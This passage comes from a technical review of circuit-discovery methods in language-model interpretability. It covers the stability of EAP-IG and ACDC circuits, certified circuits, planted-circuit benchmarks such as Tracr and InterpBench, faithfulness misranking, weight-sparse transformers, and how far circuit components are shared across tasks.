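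The results on subject–verb agreement were similar. Another 75 circuits varied in structure but worked well across bands, and only one of the five models had a reliable advantage on the original band. The researchers also repeated the copying comparison with EAP-IG. It selected quite different edges from ACDC (overlap of 0.28 to 0.60), but its circuits also showed no consistent advantage. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's reached at most 15% accuracy, so larger EAP-IG circuits that recovered at least half of the model's performance provide a more useful comparison. Their advantage was 0.8 to 4.6 points.

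### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux, who also led the XOR study, and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary in GPT-2 Small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They ran the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset to make a new one of the same size. The same prompt can be drawn more than once, so a typical bootstrap dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts. The researchers also generated new prompts and paraphrased existing ones.

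The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits on the indirect-object task, except in the last row, which covers all the tasks tested. The other tasks are war dates and subject–verb agreement, but subject–verb agreement was not tested with paraphrases.

| Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
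| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Average over models and tasks | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Resampling old prompts changes a circuit more than writing new ones, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. But the experiments seem to have differed in other ways too. With resampled prompts, the circuits in the ordinary Llama model gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new prompts. Circuits that fail on two-thirds of prompts may vary because the search did not work, in which case their variation is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

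Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search that differed in how they estimated effects, combined scores across prompts and ablated edges. On the indirect-object task, one version's overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.071. But these circuits contained only 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. In a circuit this small, replacing one edge out of six reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.71. By contrast, GPT-2 Small's circuit for subject–verb agreement had a perfect overlap of 1.00 under resampling. In the tests of different settings, most versions of that circuit consisted of a single edge.

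The instability starts with the edge scores, which vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small on one prompt at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the mean over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of its value. An error of that size would rarely remove an edge far above the cutoff, but it can easily swap the ranks of two edges close to it.

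Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 resamples. The overlap is worth reporting, but it is a poor test of whether a circuit is right. The one-edge circuit would pass easily. Every Pythia model in the copying study falls below 0.8 even for repeated searches within one band, although each model's circuits work almost equally well on one another's prompts. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from small samples or inaccurate estimates.

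### Certificates of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose keeping only the parts that a search selects consistently. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with a fixed probability p.
2. Run the search on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part is selected.
4. Keep a part if the counts show, with a correction for testing many parts, that its selection rate is above a threshold such as 95%.

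The procedure leaves out parts that the search selects only some of the time. In return, it guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset cannot overturn the decisions about the other parts. A change can be adding, removing or replacing one example. The number of changes covered is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

where τ is now the required selection rate. The reasoning is short. If r examples change, all of them disappear from the smaller dataset with probability pʳ, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The change can therefore lower a part's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A part that started above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

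With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the certificate covers one change. With p = 0.99, it covers 59 changes, but together they could lower a part's selection rate from 95% to just over 50%. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that the part would still pass the original threshold, but the proof shows only that a majority of runs would still select it. Someone who repeated the whole procedure on the changed dataset might therefore have to leave the part out.

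Large values of r also require running the search on very small datasets. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so with p = 0.99 a run gets one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs get none. An edge could then reach a selection rate of 95% only if the search also returned it for an empty dataset, so the results must depend on how the program handles empty datasets. The certificate for the standard indirect-object prompts covers nine changes and is easier to trust, because p = 0.95 leaves about five prompts per run.

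On held-out prompts for that task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 Small matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30%. For war dates, it needed 1% instead of 4%. Anani and colleagues report the best of nine combinations of p and τ for each test, which favours their method. In image classifiers, certified circuits had 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 78% for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

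A search can receive a certificate for consistent results even if those results are wrong. For example, a search that returned the same arbitrary edges for every dataset would receive a perfect certificate. The guarantee also does not cover a different search method or kind of ablation. The procedure could even damage a good circuit if the network has interchangeable routes. If half the runs select edge A and half select edge B, neither edge passes, and the certified circuit loses a step that every individual circuit had. The accuracies suggest that this was not a serious problem in the tasks tested, but something similar happened to the strict set of edges in Pythia-1.4b.

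### What stays the same

Some studies nevertheless report that circuits are stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components changed roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Anani and colleagues repeated their procedure with 40 random seeds on the same image classifier and found an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds affected only which images each run deleted, and averaging 1,000 runs removes most of that variation, so the overlap is evidence that the procedure is stable but does not show that separately trained networks have the same circuits.

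These findings are compatible with the unstable edges partly because two circuits can use the same heads for the same jobs and still differ in many of the connections between them. Tigges and colleagues compared heads and the algorithm those heads carry out, while the copying study compared edges. In the copying study, the edges common to all five conditions made up only 27 to 74% of a circuit, depending on the model, but they linked 48 to 91% of its components. These shared edges included most of the machinery already known to copy text, in which one set of heads records which word came before and a second set uses that record to find the word to copy.

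The edges that change are also mostly near the cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG score as an independent check. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, their figures would put a typical edge from the common set at about rank 400 to 500, and a typical edge found in only one condition between ranks 1,100 and 3,300. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the war-date task in GPT-2 Small. The 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

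Repeating a search can separate the edges it selects reliably from those it selects by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most searches select. However, a stable set of heads does not guarantee a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same head kept its general role in the indirect-object task but carried different signals for different prompt templates.

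## Networks whose circuits are known or made small

Repeating a search shows whether its results are consistent, but not whether they are right, because nobody knows which circuit an ordinary network uses. Some researchers therefore build networks around a circuit they chose and check whether a search finds it. Others train networks with so few connections that a person can follow a circuit from start to finish.

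### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program, written in a small language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. Operations that change the value at each token separately become MLP blocks, and those that select certain tokens and average a value over them become attention heads.

One example program computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx", it produces these values:

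| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token an x? (MLP block) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
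5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and connect the parts.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, twelve for the input and one for each of the two variables. Anyone can read the correct circuit from the program, but the network looks nothing like a trained one because most of its weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, so they overlap as they do in trained networks. However, the unused components remain empty, so a search can still rule them out easily.

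### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train more realistic networks with known circuits in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. For a Tracr program, they assign each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of a new transformer, which also has heads with no assigned role.

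They then train the new network with interchange interventions. They make the same intervention on a component of the new network and on its counterpart in the compiled network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. An earlier version of this method did not include interventions on the spare components, so those components could still affect the output.

Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2, with component A carrying all the information about x. Training might instead produce a network that adds A = 3x to two spare components, B = x and C = 2 − x. The table shows what happens on input 1 when one component takes the value it would have on input 5.

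| Component replaced | Actual output | Intended output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 17 | 17 |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

This network passes every test on A, although B and C also affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also intervene on spare components and penalise any change in the output. They trained their main networks until the networks made no errors of either kind on a validation set.

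Components outside the planted circuit can still add a constant to the output. Replacing them with their averages had no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

In the plotted example, the trained weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary network. When the researchers ablated the components that ACDC had rejected, the trained networks also behaved more like ordinary ones than the compiled networks did. But each network performs a single small task, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks.

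### Scoring a search against the planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues score each search method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random edge from the planted circuit above a random edge outside it. On 16 Tracr networks, ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and two searches that train masks, one over components and one over edges. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and EAP-IG are equally good, but with only 16 small networks the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

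Earlier comparisons scored methods against circuits found by hand and did not show whether ACDC or the search over components performed better. Tests on planted circuits favored ACDC, whose AUC is higher about 74% of the time when one result is drawn at random from each method.

The poor result for plain EAP is harder to interpret. EAP relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training had continued until no errors were left. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as an easy test that any method must pass before anyone trusts it on a large language model, but a method could also fail the test because of how the networks were trained.

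Using edges as the answer key is also a problem because the training controls what components do but does not directly control which connections they use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* converted ten of the planted circuits into sets of edges and found that the listed edges could leave out part of the computation. One circuit had 30 listed edges, but reproducing the original evaluation required 587, because that evaluation keeps everything a selected component sends out.

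On all ten tasks, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the planted circuit agreed with the full network's answers at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. The gaps were small because the planted circuits agreed on 97 to 100% of answers. Still, a researcher who chose the circuit with the best agreement would often have rejected the planted one.

### A shared benchmark for language models

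Planted circuits exist only in small networks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for language models, with four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task, and the other tests how well they locate a variable of a proposed algorithm in the model's activations.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Each method was scored by the area under the curve of its circuits' faithfulness at several sizes. This measure doesn't require knowing the correct circuit, and it prevents entrants from winning by reporting only the circuit size that scores best. For variables, the competition tested whether interventions changed the output as expected.

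Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods (such as EAP) and methods that optimise masks were best at finding circuits. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also helped in the competition. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

Some competition entries improved on the variable results by using non-linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that such maps can reach perfect scores on networks with random weights, so a higher score may reflect a more flexible map.

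Mask searches did well on this benchmark, but they did less well than ACDC at finding planted edges. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ. Still, a mask search optimises faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the model's output, and the benchmark measures roughly the same thing. The benchmark's rankings are therefore only as reliable as that measure.

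### When the worse circuit gets the better score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether the better of two equal-sized circuits also gets the better faithfulness score. Its main faithfulness score measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. The better circuit is the one that more often gives the same answer as the model on separate test prompts or, for war dates, the one that more often names a later year. A pair counts as misranked if the worse circuit gets the better faithfulness score.

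The researchers ran four search methods on four language-model tasks: indirect objects, war dates, docstrings and acronyms. They compared circuits that the same method found on the same task, and calculated faithfulness with three kinds of replacement value. The standard of comparison always used values from other prompts.

| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
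|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Mask over edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The first column is the fairest comparison because both measures use the same kind of ablation. Among its 959 misranked pairs, the median difference between the two circuits was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs differed by at least 5 points. The researchers tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Two equally good circuits could easily differ by that much, and faithfulness would then pick the "worse" one about half the time. Sampling noise probably explains much of these error rates.

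The other columns have a different weakness, which is that the yardstick is itself an ablation test. It measures what the circuit does when values from other prompts replace everything outside it. When faithfulness uses zeros, a misranked pair shows that the two ablation methods disagree, but not which better reflects the intact model. The paper acknowledges that a circuit can also match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

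The planted circuits only partly solve this problem. The researchers know which components should matter in them, but still used the yardstick to decide which circuit was better. They altered the ten planted circuits by swapping some edges for others, and compared each altered version with the original. When ablation used values from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on the yardstick got the better faithfulness score in 50 of 1,769 comparisons (about 3%). When it used zeros, the number rose to 539 (about 30%). The networks were trained with values from other inputs, and Gupta and colleagues had already found that zeros disturb them, so the 30% result is more informative about zero ablation than about faithfulness in general.

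### Restoring signals from the intact network

According to the paper, circuits are misranked because ablation changes the conditions under which they work. The components in the circuit still run, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. Suppose a head in one circuit also uses a signal about sentence structure from a component outside that circuit. Replacing the signal may make the head fail, even though it works well in the intact model. Another circuit whose heads do not need the signal will then score better.

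Values from real prompts do not necessarily avoid this, because a signal that is normal in its own prompt can still distort the output of a head that is processing a different one.

To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs, half from the language models and half from the planted networks. The members of each pair differed by at least 0.5 points on the yardstick and were misranked on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, the researchers tried up to 50 random choices of replaced signals to restore to their values in the intact model. These choices covered between 5% and 80% of the groups into which they had sorted the connections. They looked for a choice that reversed the ranking on one set of prompts and checked it on the other.

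This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the connections into a single component. A small change in a circuit's inputs can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

The result is weaker evidence that restoring signals corrects the ranking, because a search with up to 50 attempts has many chances to reverse the order of two similar circuits. If each attempt had only a 10% chance of reversing the ranking on both sets of prompts, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. The researchers did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and count how often it made the ranking wrong. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

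### Training with almost every weight at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) changes how a network is trained instead of searching for a circuit in a densely connected one. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept usually fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

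Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, as ordinary dense networks do.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of units that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The units were single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the training text.

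Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how Gao and colleagues measure circuit size. They count an edge for every non-zero weight between two selected units, so a dense circuit has more edges than a sparse one with the same number of units. The difference still matters because anyone interpreting a circuit has to explain each edge.

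Gao and colleagues had a lot of freedom in the mask search. They tuned its settings over as many as 256 runs for each combination of model and task, and rescaled the pruned model's outputs afterwards. Both kinds of model went through this search, so that freedom is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them. Removing the selected units from the otherwise intact sparse model also severely impaired its performance, as expected if the model relies on them.

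### A circuit that closes strings

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 units and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

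The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. An analyst can inspect all 41, but could not inspect every connection of a typical head in GPT-2 Small.

The description is still a simplification because it treats what the head searches for as constant. Fixing this at a constant value raised the loss on general code by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when Gao and colleagues removed the head's output. By this measure, the simplification loses about a sixth of what the head contributes.

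A second circuit was tested more strongly, because it predicted errors that nobody had looked for. The model has to close a list of numbers with either one bracket or two. According to Gao and colleagues, it marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. Both tests used the whole model instead of the isolated circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way.

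The published diagram of this circuit shows 7 units and 4 edges but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide overlapping computations if used carelessly. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

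Gao and colleagues note that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, the demanding test once applied to the indirect-object circuit. In early experiments, replacing the units outside a circuit with values from the training text disrupted the circuit much more than replacing them with averages. They argue that using averages is more likely to make a circuit look worse than it is than to make it look better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* finds that ablation methods disagree, which suggests that their argument should be checked for each circuit.

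### The cost of sparsity and the link to dense models

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply large blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

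They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond through "bridges", which are fitted maps that translate between them before each attention and MLP block. During training, they also required the combined network to work when it switched from one model to the other partway through.

In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one was correct. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

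These results show that a signal found in the sparse model can steer the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The fitted map may be working through a dormant route like those Makelov and colleagues described.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights have a recognisable function. It examined one of the sparse models trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense ones. The paper counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable, so the share of all weights with an explanation is high almost by definition in a model where 999 out of 1,000 are zero. The share among the non-zero weights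 is more informative, but an explanation of a weight in one circuit may be incomplete because the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits.

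## The same tasks analysed by component and by neuron

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks, like single weights, can serve several circuits at once. A circuit for addition may consist largely of parts that the model also uses for every other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested two properties that faithfulness does not measure. A circuit is consistent if the model relies on the same parts for different examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

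They searched five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters for circuits, first using attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, then using single MLP neurons. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the multiple-choice science questions in ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

### How the two properties are measured

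Most circuit searches average each part's score over all the prompts and return one circuit per task. Li and Subramani instead find a separate circuit for each example. They score every part with EAP-IG, which here rates whole parts rather than edges, and keep the top 10%. The parts that appear in at least half of these circuits form the consensus circuit. Reuse is the size of the consensus circuit divided by the size of a per-example circuit.

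Suppose four examples give the circuits ABCD, ABCE, ABFG and ACHI. Only A, B and C appear in at least half of them, so reuse is 3/4, or 75%. If a part had to appear in every circuit, only A would count and reuse would be 25%.

The other two measures rely on ablation. Removing any two dozen components usually harms a model, so as a control Li and Subramani also ablate a random set of the same size. The figures in this table are invented too.

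| Ablated parts | Accuracy on the task | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| The task's own consensus circuit | 20% | 60 |
| A random set of the same size | 60% | 20 |
| Another task's consensus circuit (average of five) | 30% | 50 |

Necessity is the extra damage from removing the circuit rather than the random set, divided by the original accuracy: (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. The specificity gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points. This circuit matters much more than random parts do, but only slightly more than other tasks' circuits.

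In the real models, median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Both figures are well above chance, because a part with a one-in-ten chance of being selected in each example would almost never appear in half of a large set of examples. They also depend on the threshold. When a part had to appear in every example, component circuits shrank to roughly a third of their size and no neurons remained.

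Li and Subramani repeated the ablations with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP). RelP also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it treats certain non-linear steps, such as the attention pattern, as constant when calculating the gradient.

| Circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Gap in points, zeros | Gap in points, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
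| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse.

### Components that every task needs

Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a per-example circuit contains 24 of these components. For addition, an average of 23.7 of the 24 are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 have an overlap (Jaccard index) of at least 0.85, so high reuse and similar circuits across tasks are almost inevitable here. Removing nearly every MLP block would also damage performance on almost any task.

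The random control can't fully correct for this. A random set of 24 components from this model has fewer than three MLP blocks on average, while a set with the same mix of components as the circuit would have to share at least 22 MLP blocks with it. Necessity in the Gemma models may therefore reflect the importance of MLP blocks in general.

Gemma does not explain the whole result, however. In Llama 3.2 3B, heads make up more than half of a typical per-example circuit, yet the specificity gap was −0.6 points. Li and Subramani also split each pair of task circuits into shared and exclusive parts. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive parts removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on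 the other tasks.

The scoring method affected component circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit for the indirect-object task, while attention heads make up 81% of the RelP circuit.

A component circuit can show that a task depends on components the model also uses for other tasks, but it gives little reason to think those components form a mechanism specific to that task. Editing them to change one behaviour may therefore alter many others.

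The role of the shared parts is less clear. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six consensus circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani did not analyse further. The other three are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to words that matter for the task, such as the names in indirect-object prompts. These descriptions are based on attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) warns that a head can show the right attention pattern without causally supporting the task.

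### Neurons particular to a task

The neuron results support stronger claims about individual tasks, but large differences in circuit size make the tasks harder to compare. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus circuit has about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge and 6,900 for the colour questions. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.025. Low overlap between neuron circuits is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use different neurons.

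Circuit size can also distort the specificity gap. The circuit for the colour questions is more than five times as large as the average circuit for the other tasks, which might be why removing it does more damage. ARC Challenge provides better evidence because its circuit is small. Removing its roughly 170 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on the task by more than half, while removing other tasks' circuits, which averaged about 2,600 neurons, reduced it by roughly 30%.

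The altered prompts in the ARC searches contain the same answers in a different order, so the searches favour parts that respond to the position of the right answer. The neurons they find do not necessarily store scientific knowledge. Which parts count as particular to a task depends on how the prompts are altered.

A task can have many stable neurons even when reuse is low. A circuit containing a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's neurons has about 24,000, so even a reuse of 3.9% would leave more than 900. Circuit size alone does not explain the low reuse, because limiting the per-example circuits to the top 1% of neurons raises average reuse in this model only from about 9% to 12%.

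A consensus circuit can miss components that matter for a task. For indirect objects, ablating the consensus neurons left accuracy unchanged. This might be because the known mechanism in GPT-2 Small consists mostly of attention heads, which the neuron search leaves out. A test with sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B suggests another reason. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top latents reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template and that the latents that select the name vary between examples. Each per-example set has more than a thousand latents, so some of the drop may come from removing so many.

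A per-example circuit can therefore support an explanation of one answer even when the consensus circuit explains little. That explanation may not apply to another input sentence, so an analyst would have to test it there.

### Shared parts and shared computation

The mean-ablation results in the table above partly answer the objection that zero ablation is crude. Losses under the two methods were strongly correlated (0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons), and the contrast between components and neurons remained. But replacing a part's activation with its average also removes its information about the current input, so these results do not rule out effects that come from removing whole parts. Replacing activations with values from other prompts would be a further check.

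Removing a whole component can also make two tasks seem to share computation when they don't, even if the ablation method is perfect. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and if two tasks use different neurons in the same block, removing the block harms both. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit reappear in a circuit for naming the colours of objects. Overlap alone does not establish a shared algorithm, although Merullo and colleagues took it as a sign of one.

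*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of circuits at the level of edges, with each pair covering variants of the same task. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Those 43 pairs had a median overlap of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 for pairs in which only one circuit transferred. Pairs in which neither circuit transferred had a somewhat lower overlap of 0.45.

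The same paper shows that specificity also depends on whether researchers remove the circuit or everything else. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on that task but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its edges came from the circuits found on each task separately, so a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms.

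These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani. Suppose two tasks share part S, but the first also needs X and the second also needs Y. Removing the first task's circuit, S and X, harms both tasks, so the circuit looks unspecific. Keeping only that circuit supports just the first task. To find what is specific to one task, researchers need to test the parts only that task uses separately or check what the circuit can do alone.

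### One system at two levels of description

Causal emergence, a theory that Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced in 2013, helps explain why two descriptions of one system can have different causal properties. It uses a measure called effective information. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) describes this as the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects when the interventions set the system to every state equally often.

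An invented system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it always stays in state 4. Its effective information is 2 − (3/4) log₂3, or 0.81 bits. Grouping states 1 to 3 into one state, A, gives a coarser description in which A always leads to A and 4 to 4. With two states and no randomness, this description has effective information of 1 bit.

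The increase depends on setting the system to A half the time, even though A covers three of the four states. If the experimenter sets it to A three-quarters of the time, the result is 0.81 bits again. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) attributes a similar objection to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but reports that other measures of causation also show an increase at coarser levels. The example shows only that a coarse description can be more regular than a fine one without either being wrong. The circuit results do not settle whether components or neurons are the better causal units.

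### Sparse features and groups of neurons

To be usable, an intermediate unit of analysis would have to be more consistent than neurons and more specific than components. Li and Subramani tried sparse-autoencoder latents, which researchers often call features, in Gemma 2 2B.

| Unit | Number in the model | Average size of consensus circuit | Average reuse | Specificity gap, share of original accuracy |
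|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | about 23 | above 90% | −0.2% |
| Sparse features | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |

The features behaved much like neurons. They were reused more, but most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 13% for features and 10% for neurons. Autoencoders with four times as many features did no better on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked.

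In the one model tested, ablating feature circuits did about as much damage as ablating neuron circuits, with a tenth as many units. The method accounts for part of the difference in size, because it kept 10% of the features that received a score on each example. That is at most about 3,100, compared with 24,000 neurons. The autoencoders also left between 6% and 53% of the variation in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The ablations preserved this unexplained part, so it may still have carried information about the ablated features.

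Researchers disagree about whether features are worth the extra step. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls feature circuits cleaner and easier for people to interpret, but says that searching them by intervention takes too much computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons did as well as features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out prompts. They made this possible by measuring activations inside the MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs, and by scoring the neurons with RelP.

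This result is compatible with low reuse. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over sentences from fixed templates, which favours neurons that matter for the task in general. They acknowledge that fairly complete neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily and that researchers need principled ways to group the neurons.

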